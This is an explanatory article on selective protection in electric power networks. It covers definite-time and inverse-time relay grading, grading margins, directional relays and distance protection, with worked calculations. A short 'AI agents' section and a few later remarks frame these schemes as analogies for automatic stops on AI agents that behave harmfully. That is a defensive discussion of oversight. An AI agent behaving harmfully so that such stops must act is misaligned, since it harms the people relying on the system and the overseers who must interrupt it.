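# Selective Protection by Delay or by Measurement: Time-Graded and Unit Schemes, and What They Suggest for AI Safeguards

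## What is selective protection, and what are its two methods?

In electric power engineering, selective protection means disconnecting only the faulty part of a network while the rest stays in service. Faults occur on every power system, however well designed. According to *Fundamentals of Protection Practice*, a chapter of Schneider Electric's Network Protection & Automation Guide, the arc at a fault can burn through copper conductors within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. No human operator can react that quickly, so automatic devices have to detect the fault and cut off the current, and the hard part is disconnecting no more of the network than necessary.

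### A small network

Suppose a power source feeds three towns in a row. Line section 1 runs from the source to the first town, section 2 from the first town to the second, and section 3 from the second to the third. Each section has a circuit breaker at its start, a switch that can interrupt a short-circuit current. Beside each breaker is a relay, a device that takes measurements and uses them to determine when to signal the breaker to open. Each breaker and relay has the same number as its section.

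A relay cannot connect directly to a high-voltage line. A current transformer between the two scales the line current down to a level that is safe for the relay, as IEEE's *Protective relaying* explains.

A fault is an abnormal condition that requires disconnection, such as a short circuit. Suppose a storm blows a branch across the conductors of section 3. A heavy current runs from the source through all three sections to the branch, and all three relays measure it. Relay 3 should trip, which means it should automatically signal its breaker to open. The third town then loses power, and the other two keep their supply. If relay 1 trips instead, the fault current also stops, but all three towns lose power.

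Each relay protects one part of the system, called its zone, which here is a single section. Ideally, neighbouring zones overlap at the breaker so that every part of the network is in at least one zone. Space and cost sometimes prevent this. Schneider Electric's engineers point out that where current transformers fit on only one side of a breaker, the short stretch between transformer and breaker lacks full protection, and the designer has to arrange for the remote end of the line to trip as well.

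Back-up protection covers the cases where breaker 3 jams or relay 3 fails. In the small network, relay 2 can provide remote back-up. It measures the same fault current, waits long enough for breaker 3 to open, and opens breaker 2 if the current persists. The second and third towns then both lose supply. A second relay beside relay 3 would provide local back-up and limit the loss to one town, but it would not help if breaker 3 jammed. Both kinds of back-up are deliberately slower than the main device, which engineers call primary protection, so that the main device can act first.

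Schneider Electric advises that primary and back-up protection should share no equipment, but says utilities rarely achieve this. It also recommends that the two work on different principles, so that an unusual event that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

### What engineers ask of a protection system

Schneider Electric defines selectivity, also called discrimination, by its result, which is that only the breakers needed to isolate the fault open. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has an entry in its online vocabulary, Electropedia's *selectivity of protection* (1995), that defines the term as the ability to identify the faulty section. The two definitions usually coincide, but one of the two methods below disconnects the right section without any device locating the fault.

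Selectivity is one requirement among several. Altuve, Zimmerman and Tziouvaras (2015), in *Maximizing Line Protection Reliability, Speed, and Sensitivity*, define the others:

- speed: operating within a short time of the start of the fault, counting the relay, any communication link and the breaker;
- sensitivity: detecting even the smallest faults in the zone;
- dependability: tripping when a trip is required;
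- security: not tripping when no trip is required.

Reliability consists of dependability and security. Electropedia's *reliability of protection* (1995) defines reliability as a probability, and Electropedia's *security of protection* (1995) defines security as the probability of no unwanted trips, both under given conditions over a given time.

These qualities conflict even in the small network. If relay 1 is set to trip the instant it measures a heavy current, it will be very fast, but every fault on section 3 will black out all three towns. Sensitivity can also cause unnecessary trips. A dry branch conducts badly, so the fault current through it can be hardly larger than the load on a winter evening. A relay with a threshold low enough to detect this fault may also trip on the winter load.

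Adding relays does not remove the conflict between dependability and security. With two relays at breaker 3, the engineer still has to choose whether either one can trip it alone or both must operate. Schneider Electric notes that if each device fails with probability x, both fail together with probability x². The table extends this calculation to unwanted trips, assuming that each relay has a 1% chance of failing to trip when it should and a 1% chance of tripping when it should not, and that the relays fail independently.

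| Arrangement at one breaker | Chance of failing to trip | Chance of an unwanted trip |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | about 2% |
| Two relays, both needed | about 2% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, any two needed | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

Only the last arrangement does better than a single relay in both columns, and it requires two extra relays. The comparison optimistically assumes that relays fail independently, but the same wrong setting entered in every relay would make them all fail at once.

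The right arrangement depends on which mistake does more harm. At a busbar, the common conductor where the lines of a substation meet, an unwanted trip can cut off a wide area, so engineers have long required two systems to operate before it trips. On other important circuits they often let either system trip alone. Altuve and colleagues see a general bias towards dependability among protection engineers, which reflects the spare routes in most power systems, where another line can often carry the load if a healthy line trips by mistake. They add that this is changing. The small network has no spare route, so every unwanted trip there cuts power to at least one town.

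The balance between dependability and security tends to shift after each incident. In *Dependability Versus Security*, Pond, Lu and Mack (2009) describe the usual cycle, in which a utility makes a relay more sensitive after it fails to trip, then is tempted to reverse the change when the line trips unnecessarily some years later. They argue that modern relays can deliver both dependability and security if engineers stop copying the settings of older equipment. Some of their remedies still involve trade-offs. For example, delaying the most sensitive elements by five to seven cycles of the alternating current, roughly a tenth of a second, improves security but makes the relay slightly slower.

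Utilities in North America report how often their protection fails to work correctly, which they call a "misoperation". ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) uses the term for failing to operate, operating late, and operating when not required. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, reports 1,085 misoperations against 19,370 protection operations in 2024, or 5.6%, in its *State of Reliability* (2025). Misoperations also featured in 34 of that year's 60 transmission-related events. NERC attributes 26% of misoperations to incorrect settings.

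Most of these errors are failures of security, or unnecessary trips, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study for the US Department of Energy, found to be by far the largest category. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) recorded 53 misoperations in western North America in the last quarter of 2025, of which six were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. WECC rates these as more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system longer than the design allows and remote protection has to clear it.

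### The two methods

Schneider Electric names two general methods of achieving selectivity: time grading and unit systems.

In time grading, several relays with different delays respond to the same fault, but only the relay for the faulty zone completes its trip, and "the others make incomplete operations and then reset." In the small network, relay 3 has the shortest delay and relay 1 the longest. The delays differ by enough for the breaker nearer the fault to stop the current before the next relay trips. When the branch falls on section 3, all three relays start timing. Relay 3 finishes first and opens its breaker, the current stops, and relays 1 and 2 reset. If the fault is on section 2, the fault current doesn't reach relay 3, so relay 2 finishes first.

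The order of the delays determines which breaker opens first, without any of the three relays locating the fault. The same delays also provide back-up. If breaker 3 jams, the current continues until relay 2 completes its own delay and opens breaker 2. The weakness is that any relay with a deliberate delay also applies it to faults in its own section, where no other device would act first.

A unit system responds only to faults inside a defined zone. It usually compares measurements at the zone's boundaries, so each section of the small network would need a second current transformer at its far end and a link between the two. With the branch across section 3, the current entering that section no longer matches the current leaving it, and its unit system trips at once, without waiting for any other relay. Sections 1 and 2 carry the same heavy current, but as much leaves them as enters, so their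 unit systems don't trip. The severity of a fault also has little effect on the speed of a unit system, whereas it often affects the speed of a time-graded one.

If breaker 3 jams, the unit system on section 2 will not clear the fault, however long it lasts, because the fault is outside its zone. Engineers therefore often add time-graded relays as back-up on circuits with unit protection.

Terms vary between sources. Electropedia's *unit protection* (1995) defines the term by the comparison of quantities at each end of the section, and notes that in the United States it means the protection of a generator. Electropedia's *non-unit protection* (1995) describes the counterpart, which measures at one end only, sometimes with an exchange of logic signals between the ends, and whose selectivity may depend on time settings. Schneider Electric's *Terminology* uses a narrower term, unrestricted protection,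 for a system that has no clearly defined zone and is selective only through time grading.

Selective protection can also be divided into more than two methods. The textbook *Protection of Electrical Networks* lists four: the size of the current, time, the exchange of information between devices, and directional or differential protection. The first works because a fault further from the source draws a weaker current, so a suitable threshold can separate near faults from distant ones. As the longer list shows, some schemes fall between pure delay and full comparison. The division into two is still a clearer place to start, because it separates waiting from measuring.

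### What waiting costs

If delay were harmless, time grading would be sufficient nearly everywhere, and it is the simpler of the two. But the energy that a fault releases is proportional to the square of the current multiplied by the duration:

E ∝ I² × t

Clearing a fault in a tenth of a second instead of one second therefore reduces the energy to a tenth. Doubling the current quadruples the energy, so the protection would have to act four times as fast to keep the energy the same. According to Schneider Electric, heavy fault currents can damage equipment even away from the arc if they continue for more than a few seconds.

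On large networks, a fault can also disrupt synchronism, the condition in which the generators of an alternating-current system turn in step with one another. During a nearby short circuit, a generator cannot deliver its full power to the network, but its turbine keeps driving it, so it speeds up and moves ahead of the others. If the fault ends soon enough, the generator settles back into step. Otherwise it loses synchronism, and a fault on one line can cause the whole system to collapse. The more heavily loaded the network, the less time the protection has to act. Operators pay for faster protection because it improves safety and lets the same lines carry more power.

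How fast a fault must be cleared also depends on its type. Short circuits between the phase conductors, the separate live wires of a line, disturb the system more than a fault from one conductor to earth, so they need faster clearance.

These drawbacks largely explain where engineers use each method. Distribution circuits, which carry power over the last stretch to consumers, do not normally need fast clearance, and Schneider Electric reports that time-graded systems usually protect them. Generating plant and extra-high-voltage networks, which are central to long-distance transmission, need the fastest clearance attainable, so engineers normally use unit systems there. Engineers also run several primary systems in parallel on extra-high-voltage lines, possibly of different types, because waiting for a slow back-up could put the network's stability at risk. The small network, with its single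 source and towns in a row, resembles a distribution circuit, so time grading would be the usual choice.

### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over a series of steps with limited human supervision, choosing and carrying out actions such as running code or sending messages. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages or hand work to one another. Usage of these terms is still settling, and OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* introduces a report meant to clarify them. Governance bodies have begun to treat the ability to stop agents as a separate requirement. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes multi-agent stability and interruptibility among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

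The engineers' vocabulary applies to such systems only by analogy, and none of the engineering works above proposes that analogy. Here a fault is an agent that behaves harmfully or wrongly, and a trip is an automatic stop. An AI safeguard may have to act before anyone knows which agent is at fault. It would then lack both the time that grading needs and the measurement that a unit system needs, and the question is which design would serve it best.

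## How does deliberate delay single out the faulty section?

Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*, another chapter of the company's protection guide, describes the simplest device for time grading, the definite-time relay. The relay has two settings, a current threshold and a delay, and the delay is the same however large the fault current is.

### One fault, step by step

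Suppose relays 3, 2 and 1 of the small network have delays of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 seconds, and each breaker needs 0.1 seconds to interrupt a current. When the branch falls across section 3, the sequence is:

1. At 0 s, the fault current exceeds the threshold of all three relays, and all three start timing.
2. At 0.2 s, relay 3 completes its delay and signals breaker 3 to open.
3. At 0.3 s, breaker 3 has interrupted the current. Relay 2 is halfway through its delay and relay 1 less than a third of the way. Both reset.

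If breaker 3 jams, the current continues, relay 2 completes its delay at 0.6 s, and breaker 2 clears the fault at 0.7 s. If breaker 2 jams as well, breaker 1 clears the fault at 1.1 s. The relays provide this back-up without exchanging messages. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook Section 8.2 Relay Coordination* calls it inherent, because every relay between the source and the fault starts timing at once.

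The threshold only starts the timer and doesn't affect which breaker opens first. It has to be above the heaviest normal load and below the weakest fault current. A modern relay typically resets only when the current falls to 95% of the threshold, so Schneider Electric expects the threshold to be at least 5% above the current the circuit is rated to carry for short periods. Thresholds also stay the same or rise towards the source. Otherwise a weak fault could start a relay closer to the source without starting the one nearest the fault.

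Engineers calculate the delays starting from the far end of the line. GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Overcurrent Relays*, a textbook chapter from the era of relays with moving parts, explains that each relay has to wait for the next one out, so engineers can't set its delay until they know the next one's.

### Why the size of the current is not enough

Relays would not need to wait if the current alone revealed which section a fault was in. A more distant fault does draw less current, because the line's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) increases with length. An engineer could therefore set each relay to trip immediately when the current reaches that of a fault at the end of its own section.

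Schneider Electric tests this idea on an 11,000-volt line. A cable 200 metres long runs from breaker C, near the source, to breaker B, and a second cable continues from there. The source and the first cable together have an impedance of 0.725 ohms, so a fault at the end of the first cable draws:

I = 11,000 / (√3 × 0.725) ≈ 8,800 A

(The √3 converts the voltage between two conductors of a three-phase line into the voltage between one conductor and neutral.) A relay at C with a threshold of 8,800 A would in theory protect the whole cable. But a fault just before breaker B and a fault just after it may be only a few metres apart, and their currents differ by about 0.1%, or 9 A, which is too little for any practical relay setting to distinguish.

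The strength of the source varies far more than that. In this example it ranges from 250 megavolt-amperes (MVA) down to 130 MVA, depending on what is running upstream. At 130 MVA, even a fault right beside breaker C draws no more than 6,800 A, so the relay would not trip for any fault on its own cable. By the same calculation, a fault at the far end of the cable would draw about 5,400 A instead of 8,800 A, a drop of 38%, which is nearly 400 times the difference the relay would have to detect.

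Current is enough to identify the faulty section where a large impedance separates two breakers. A transformer further along the same line limits the current from a fault on its far side to 2,200 A. A fault on the cable leading to the transformer draws at least 5,250 A, even with the weak source. Schneider Electric therefore sets the relay at B to 2,860 A, which is 2,200 A plus 20% for relay errors and 10% for variations in system impedance. The relay then responds to every fault on the cable and to none beyond the transformer. It needs no delay to do this, as ABB's *Protection criteria for medium voltage networks* (2017) points out.

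### Inverse-time relays

Most neighbouring breakers have no transformer between them, so engineers cannot do without delay. They can, however, make the delay depend on the current, so that a relay trips sooner when the fault is heavier. On the standard inverse curve, the most common choice, the operating time is:

t = TMS × 0.14 / (Ir^0.02 − 1)

- t is the operating time in seconds.
- TMS is the time multiplier setting, which the engineer chooses. It stretches or shrinks the whole curve.
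- Ir is the fault current divided by the relay's current setting, so Ir = 10 means a current ten times the setting.

If the current is ten times the setting and the TMS is 1, then 10^0.02 is 1.0471 and t = 0.14 / 0.0471, or 2.97 seconds. With a TMS of 0.1, the same relay would trip in 0.30 seconds. When the current equals the setting, the denominator is zero and the relay never trips.

Two other standard curves are steeper. The very inverse curve is t = TMS × 13.5 / (Ir − 1), and the extremely inverse curve is t = TMS × 80 / (Ir² − 1). The table gives the operating times for a TMS of 1.

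| Current, as a multiple of the setting | Standard inverse | Very inverse | Extremely inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 s | 13.5 s | 26.7 s |
| 5 | 4.3 s | 3.4 s | 3.3 s |
| 10 | 3.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 20 | 2.3 s | 0.7 s | 0.2 s |

The standard curve is fairly flat at high currents, so doubling the current from 10 to 20 times the setting shortens the delay by only about a quarter, but Schneider Electric finds it satisfactory in most cases. The very inverse curve suits lines on which the fault current falls steeply with distance. The extremely inverse curve suits circuits that draw a large current when switched back on, such as those supplying refrigerators and pumps, because it gives a long delay at moderate overcurrents.

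All three curves help only if the fault current differs from place to place. In many industrial systems, an impedance deliberately added to the earth connection limits every earth fault to a similar, low current. GE Vernova concludes that definite-time relays would work just as well there.

### How long is the grading margin?

The grading margin is the difference in operating time between one relay and the next. If it is too short, two breakers open for one fault. Customers on a healthy section then lose their supply, and the repair crew cannot tell from the open breakers which section to inspect. If the margin is too long, every fault nearer the source lasts longer than necessary.

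Schneider Electric divides the margin into five parts:

- Breaker time. The nearer breaker has to interrupt the current completely before the next relay finishes timing.
- Relay timing error. The nearer relay may run late and the next one early.
- Overshoot. A relay can keep operating briefly after the current stops. In an old relay with a rotating disc, for example, the disc coasts on.
- Current-transformer error. The transformer does not reproduce the line current exactly, and an inverse-time relay converts the wrong current into the wrong delay.
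- Safety margin. This ensures that the next relay just fails to trip.

The formula for the minimum margin t' adds them up:

t' = [(2E_R + E_CT) / 100] × t + t_CB + t_o + t_s

E_R is the relay's timing error and E_CT is the allowance for the current transformers, both in per cent. t is the operating time of the relay nearer the fault. The last three terms are the breaker time, the overshoot and the safety margin. E_CT is omitted for definite-time relays because their delay does not depend on the size of the current.

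For an electromechanical relay (one with moving parts) that operates in 0.5 s, the timing error is 7.5% and the allowance for the current transformers is 10%, so the first term is 25% of 0.5 s, or 0.125 s. Adding 0.1 s for the breaker, 0.05 s for overshoot and 0.1 s for safety gives 0.375 s. A numerical relay, which does its timing in software, has an error of 5%, an overshoot of 0.02 s and a safety margin of 0.03 s. With the same breaker, it needs 0.25 s.

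In practice, many engineers use fixed values. Schneider Electric lists 0.4 s as typical for electromechanical relays and 0.3 s for numerical ones, and says 0.5 s was once normal. *A Systematic Approach to Meet NERC PRC-027-1 Requirements* (Patel, Paraiso and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.2 to 0.5 s for digital relays in general, and as little as 0.13 to 0.2 s for definite-time elements.

Two worked examples from ABB, both for numerical relays, show what makes up the time. The first, for definite-time stages, totals 150 milliseconds: 50 for timing errors, 50 for the breaker, 30 for what ABB calls retardation time, and 20 for safety. Retardation time is the last part of the delay, when the relay can no longer cancel its trip even if the fault disappears. The second, for inverse-time stages, totals 360 milliseconds. The breaker, retardation and safety allowances are the same, but errors in timing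 and current measurement account for 260 milliseconds. Most of that comes from the relays' timing tolerances, which are 6% for the nearer relay and about 11% for the next one. Inaccurate current measurement adds 2% and 3% respectively.

### Four relays in a row

Schneider Electric compares definite-time and inverse-time protection on a line with four relays. The table numbers the relays outwards from the source, as in the small network. For each relay, the fault current is the largest that can occur in its section, and the inverse times come from the formula for the standard curve.

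| Relay | Current setting | Largest fault current | Definite-time delay | TMS | Inverse operating time | Lead over the next relay towards the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 A | 6,000 A | 1.8 s | 0.42 | 0.95 s | – |
| 2 | 175 A | 3,500 A | 1.4 s | 0.37 | 0.84 s | 0.33 s |
| 3 | 100 A | 2,000 A | 1.0 s | 0.30 | 0.68 s | 0.36 s |
| 4 | 57.5 A | 1,200 A | 0.6 s | 0.20 | 0.45 s | 0.38 s |

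With definite-time relays, the heaviest fault lasts longest. The energy of a fault is proportional to I² × t, so a fault of 6,000 A that lasts 1.8 s releases 75 times as much energy as one of 1,200 A that lasts 0.6 s, ignoring breaker time. The inverse curve shortens the delay for the 6,000 A fault to 0.95 s, which reduces the energy by almost half. The relays still trip in the right order, with gaps slightly shorter than the 0.4 s between the definite-time relays.

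However, the inverse relay is slower for weak faults. Below about 1,500 A, relay 1 takes longer than 1.8 s on the inverse curve. If relays 2, 3 and 4 all failed to clear a 1,200 A fault, relay 1 would take about 2.1 s.

GE Vernova argues that two inverse relays that are selective at the highest current are certain to be selective at lower ones, because the gap between their curves widens as the current falls. In the four-relay example, the gap between relays 1 and 2 widens from 0.33 s at 3,500 A to 0.77 s at 1,200 A. But the argument depends on both relays using the same type of curve.

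A second example in Schneider Electric's guide pairs an extremely inverse relay with a standard inverse relay nearer the source. A TMS of 0.15 on the standard relay gives the correct margin at the current chosen for the calculation. Plotting the curves shows that the margin is too small at other currents, so the TMS has to rise to 0.275. The guide therefore recommends checking the margin at every current from the threshold to the maximum.

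### The cost of each level

With definite-time relays, each additional level adds one grading margin to the delay at the source. If the outermost relay has a delay of t_far, the margin is m and there are n relays in a row, the relay at the source has a delay of:

T = t_far + (n − 1) × m

With the values in the table, T is 1.8 s for four relays and would be 3.4 s for eight. With ABB's margin of 0.15 s and a delay of 0.1 s at the far end, T for eight relays would be 1.15 s. Faster equipment allows more levels, but each one still adds to the delay where the fault current is heaviest.

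Several things limit how large T can be. According to ABB, transformers can normally withstand a fault for 2 seconds, so the 3.4 s above is too long if a transformer carries the fault current. While a short circuit lasts, the voltage drops across the surrounding network, and the magnetic switches of low-voltage machines may release and stop them. A long fault can also start a fire.

The limit can also come from outside the plant. According to ABB, the clearing time at the utility's delivery point is too short on many industrial sites to allow full selectivity inside the plant. Schneider Electric describes a similar problem where another company owns the next relay. That company often refuses to change the relay's settings, so the engineer has to accept that the two relays will not coordinate at some fault currents.

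Engineers can recover part of the lost time by adding an instantaneous element, which trips without deliberate delay above a high current threshold. In one of Schneider Electric's examples, such an element on the outer relay acts on every fault above 500 A. The next relay towards the source then has to wait for the outer relay's slower curve only up to 500 A rather than 1,100 A, so its TMS can fall from 0.2 to 0.15.

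The threshold must allow for the first waves of a fault current, which can be higher than the steady current that follows and may trip the element for a fault beyond the intended section. A relay's reach is the part of the system it covers, and a relay overreaches when it responds to a fault further away. Stepped distance protection, the subject of the next section, depends on controlling reach.

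### What the method depends on

The relays need no communication because the engineer has set the order of tripping in advance, but that order is correct only if the settings are. Suppose a technician entered the four TMS values from the table in reverse, giving relay 1 the value 0.20 and relay 2 the value 0.30. For a fault of 3,500 A just beyond relay 2, relay 1 would trip after 0.56 s, before relay 2 could trip at 0.68 s, and the whole line would lose power.

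Such mistakes are common in protection generally. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 41% of that year's misoperations in western North America, across all types of protection, to incorrect settings. All of the misoperations due to errors in settings, logic or design involved microprocessor relays. These relays keep time more precisely than older devices, but that does not correct a delay that was set wrongly.

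Settings that were right can also become wrong when the network changes. *Mitigating the Impact of Distributed Generations on Relay Coordination* (2021) examines generators added to distribution networks. These generators can increase the short-circuit current, which speeds up inverse-time relays and narrows the time gap between the main relay and its back-up. The back-up relay may then trip first and cut off customers whose section has no fault. In the four-relay example, a 15% rise in current would narrow the gap between relays 1 and 2 from 0.33 to 0.30 s, which is tolerable, but a larger rise would narrow it further.

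A mandatory North American standard for high-voltage networks, PRC-027-1, requires protection to operate "in the intended sequence" during faults. Patel and colleagues explain that every six years, owners must either repeat their coordination study or compare fault currents with a baseline, and do a new study if the currents have risen by more than 15%. They recommend doing the study as if all unit protection were out of service, because its instantaneous trips would otherwise hide mistakes in the graded delays that back it up.

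The relays also need a signal strong enough to start them. *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid* (Slane and Mate, 2026) compares conventional rotating generators with the inverters that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. During a fault, a conventional generator often delivers five times its rated current or more. An inverter limits its current to about twice the rated value or less to protect its components from heat.

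Lower fault current slows an inverse relay considerably. If its setting is 1.25 times the rated current and its TMS is 0.1, it trips in 0.5 s at five times the rated current but needs 1.5 s at twice the rated current. An inverter that delivers less than 1.25 times its rated current would not start the relay. Zhao, Bouffard and Joós (2026), in *Pre-Fault Voltage Discrimination and Time-Domain Protection for Distribution Networks with Inverter-Based Resources*, consider traditional time-overcurrent protection inadequate in such networks and propose another way to detect faults.

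Delay alone may not single out the faulty section if relays everywhere detect the fault, however strong the signal. On a radial line, fault current flows only through the relays between the source and the fault, so only those relays start timing. In a network with no connection to earth, however, almost no fault current flows when one conductor touches the ground, but the voltages shift across the whole network. Relays that measure this shift detect it on healthy and faulty branches alike, and Schneider Electric concludes that grading generally cannot make them fully selective. By analogy, an AI safeguard that relied on delay would need a warning signal that reaches only the stops between the faulty agent and the rest of the system.

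### When the order depends on direction

Many distribution networks form a ring, so each substation can receive power from either side. Fault current also arrives from both sides. A relay that should trip early for a fault on one side should trip late, or not at all, for a fault on the other.

Engineers solve this with directional relays, which compare the current with a reference voltage to tell which way the current flows. Each relay responds only to current flowing from its substation into its own section. To set the delays, the engineer imagines the ring cut open at the source and grades the relays twice, once clockwise and once anticlockwise.

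Schneider Electric's example has one source and six sections, with a relay at each end of every section. In each direction the delays are 2.1, 1.7, 1.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 s, starting from the source. Suppose the sections are numbered clockwise from the source and a fault occurs on section 2. The clockwise current passes through the relay at the start of section 1, which has a delay of 2.1 s, and the relay at the start of section 2, which opens first, after 1.7 s. The anticlockwise current passes through sections 6, 5, 4 and 3 before it reaches the relay at the far end of section 2, which has the shortest delay on that path and opens after 0.5 s. Only section 2 is disconnected, and every substation keeps its supply.

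Without directional relays, the relay at the far end of section 1 would trip first and disconnect a healthy section. The clockwise current flows past that relay on the way to the fault, and the relay has a delay of only 0.1 s.

A second source makes grading harder and may make full selectivity impossible. Schneider Electric offers two remedies. The protection can open the ring at one source as soon as a heavy fault occurs, which leaves a ring with a single source. Or the engineer can put unit protection on the stretch between the two sources and grade the rest as usual.

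Where several loops share sections, GE Vernova knows of no way to grade the network except trial and error, and reports that some of these networks can be graded only if the operator keeps certain breakers open in normal service. It adds that loops are the norm outside distribution systems, and that the difficulty of grading them often leads engineers to choose distance protection instead.

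## How does distance protection combine measurement with delay?

A distance relay measures voltage and current at its own end of the line, and divides the voltage by the current to estimate how far away a fault is. It trips at once when the fault is clearly on its own line, and waits when the fault could be on the next one.

### Impedance as a measure of distance

Suppose a 100 km line from substation A to substation B has an impedance of 40 ohms, or 0.4 ohms per kilometre. If its conductors touch 50 km from A, the fault current from A flows through 20 ohms of line, and the voltage at the fault itself is close to zero. The voltage at A is therefore the current multiplied by 20 ohms, and dividing by the current gives the impedance up to the fault:

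Z = V / I = 20 ohms

A strong source might drive 2,000 A into the fault and leave 40,000 V at A, while a weak one might drive 1,000 A and leave 20,000 V. Voltage divided by current is 20 ohms in both cases, so the relay's reach stays the same. In the earlier cable example, however, changes in the source affected the current far more than the position of the fault did. Kasztenny (2021), in *Settings Considerations for Distance Elements in Line Protection Applications*, considers constant reach the key advantage of distance relays over overcurrent relays.

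In normal service the ratio is much higher, because the voltage is close to its full value and the current is moderate. A 345,000 V line carrying 1,000 A has a ratio of 345,000 / (√3 × 1,000), or about 199 ohms.

Relays of every generation have made the comparison with the same quantity:

S = I × Z_R − V

Z_R is the reach setting, so I × Z_R is the voltage that the measured current would produce across the length of line within the reach. If the actual voltage is lower, the fault is nearer than the reach. Because voltage and current alternate, the relay also has to compare their timing. It trips when S is within 90 degrees (a quarter of a cycle) of a reference signal. In the mho relay, a common design, the reference is a voltage, and the impedances that cause a trip fill a circle on a graph of resistance against reactance. Reactance is the part of the impedance that comes from the magnetic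 field around the conductors, and it makes up most of the impedance of a high-voltage line.

### Two zones on a 100 km line

A distance relay has several zones, each with its own reach and delay. Zone 1 trips without deliberate delay. GE Vernova's *Line Protection with Distance Relays* gives Zone 1's usual reach as 80% to 90% of the line, and 80% is 32 ohms on the example line. Zone 2 reaches past the end of the line, here to 48 ohms, or 120%. *Considerations and Benefits of Using Five Zones for Distance Protection* (Abboud, Bell and Smyth, 2018) gives Zone 2's typical delay as 20 cycles, which is a third of a second at 60 hertz.

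The line has a relay at each end, and the two relays face each other. The table shows how they respond to four faults, assuming another line with the same protection continues from B.

| Distance of fault from A | Impedance from A | Relay at A | Relay at B, facing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 4 ohms | Trips at once | Trips after 0.33 s |
| 50 km | 20 ohms | Trips at once | Trips at once |
| 98 km | 39.2 ohms | Trips after 0.33 s | Trips at once |
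| 102 km (on the next line) | 40.8 ohms | Starts timing, then resets | Does not respond |

For the fault at 102 km, the relay at the start of the next line trips at once, the current stops, and the relay at A resets. Zone 2 therefore works by time grading.

Both ends trip at once only for faults in the middle 60 km of the line. A fault in the outer 20 km at either end keeps drawing current from the opposite end for another third of a second. A signal between the two relays can remove this delay. Some utilities instead extend zone 1 past the end of the line and reclose the breaker afterwards.

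### Why the last fifth has to wait

Suppose the measured impedance can be wrong by 5% in either direction. A fault at 98 km, with a true impedance of 39.2 ohms, can then read anywhere from 37.2 to 41.2 ohms, and a fault at 102 km can read anywhere from 38.8 to 42.8 ohms. A reading of 40 ohms could come from either fault, or from any other between about 95 and 105 km. If zone 1 reached the full 40 ohms, the relay at A could trip for a fault on the next line and disconnect its own healthy line.

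Kasztenny distinguishes transient measurement errors, which a short delay can resolve, from steady ones, which remain however long the relay waits. Delay can still help with steady errors, but only if it is long enough for the neighbouring protection to finish. If the current stops within the third of a second, the fault was on the next line. If it continues, either the fault is on the line from A to B or the next line's protection has failed, and the relay at A should trip in both cases.

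Distance protection acts at once where the measurement is certain and waits where it is ambiguous. Only faults near the ends of the line are therefore cleared with a delay, whereas time grading delays the clearance of every fault in a section. The delays also need not add up towards the source. Ten 100 km lines in a row could all use the same two zones, while ten definite-time overcurrent relays would need ten different delays.

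That works only if neighbouring lines are long enough. If the line beyond B were 10 km long instead, its own zone 1 would cover 8 km, but zone 2 of the relay at A would reach 20 km past B. A fault in the last 2 km of the short line would start both lines' zone 2 timers, which have the same delay, so both lines could trip. Abboud and colleagues cite a minimum zone 2 reach of 1.18 times the line's impedance, which would still extend 18 km past B. Shortening the reach would therefore not be enough, and the relay at A would need a longer delay.

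### Where the errors come from

With an error of only 5%, zone 1 could reach 95% of the line. Engineers stop at 80% or 90% because several errors can add up. In the worst case the voltage reads low while the current reads high, and the percentage errors add:

error in Z = error in V + error in I

Kasztenny recommends allowing about 5% for error in the voltage transformer, which scales the line voltage down for the relay, and expects a typical current transformer to have an error of 5% to 10% during a fault. Together these errors could use up 15 of the 20 percentage points that an 80% setting leaves as margin. The remaining five would have to cover the relay's own error and any inaccuracy in the recorded impedance of the line.

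Small measurement errors matter more when the source is weak. A relay that receives 20 V and 10 A from its transformers calculates the same 2 ohms as one that receives 1 V and 0.5 A, but a stray 0.1 V changes the first reading by 0.5% and the second by 10%.

Current transformers can also saturate. Their iron core cannot carry the extra magnetic flux, so their output falls below the true current and the fault appears further away than it is. In an example from Abboud and colleagues, the overreaching element responded to a fault at the far end of a line within one cycle, stayed on for two, dropped out for two while the transformer was saturated, and then came on again.

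Resistance at the fault has a similar effect. Suppose the example line is purely reactive and a branch with a resistance of 20 ohms causes a fault 70 km from A. The line contributes 28 ohms of reactance, so the combined impedance is √(28² + 20²), or 34.4 ohms. This point lies outside the 32-ohm circle of a mho relay, so a slower zone or other protection has to clear the fault, even though it is within the first 80 km. Another design, whose boundary is a straight line across the graph, responds mainly to reactance and can still identify the fault as a near one.

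Current from other lines distorts the measurement for faults beyond B. Suppose a fault occurs 10 km along the next line, 44 ohms from A, and other lines at B feed in twice as much current as the line from A does. Three times the current measured at A then flows through the last 4 ohms:

Z = 40 + 3 × 4 = 52 ohms

The fault is now outside the 48-ohm reach of zone 2, so that zone of the relay at A provides no back-up for it. Current in a parallel line on the same towers can induce a voltage that raises or lowers the relay's reading, depending on the current's direction.

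Series capacitors, which utilities install to offset part of a line's reactance, cause bigger problems. Abboud and colleagues report that engineers may have to reduce zone 1 to as little as 20% of such a line, and in some cases disable the zone.

### Zone 3 and the problem of load

Zone 2 covers only the first part of the next line. To provide remote back-up for the rest, engineers can add a zone 3, which reaches beyond the next line and waits one to two seconds for the primary protection to act.

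If the next line also has an impedance of 40 ohms, zone 3 at A must reach at least 80 ohms. With the same extra current flowing in at B, a fault at the end of the next line would appear as 40 + 3 × 40 = 160 ohms. That is not far below the 199 ohms that a 345,000 V line shows at an ordinary load of 1,000 A.

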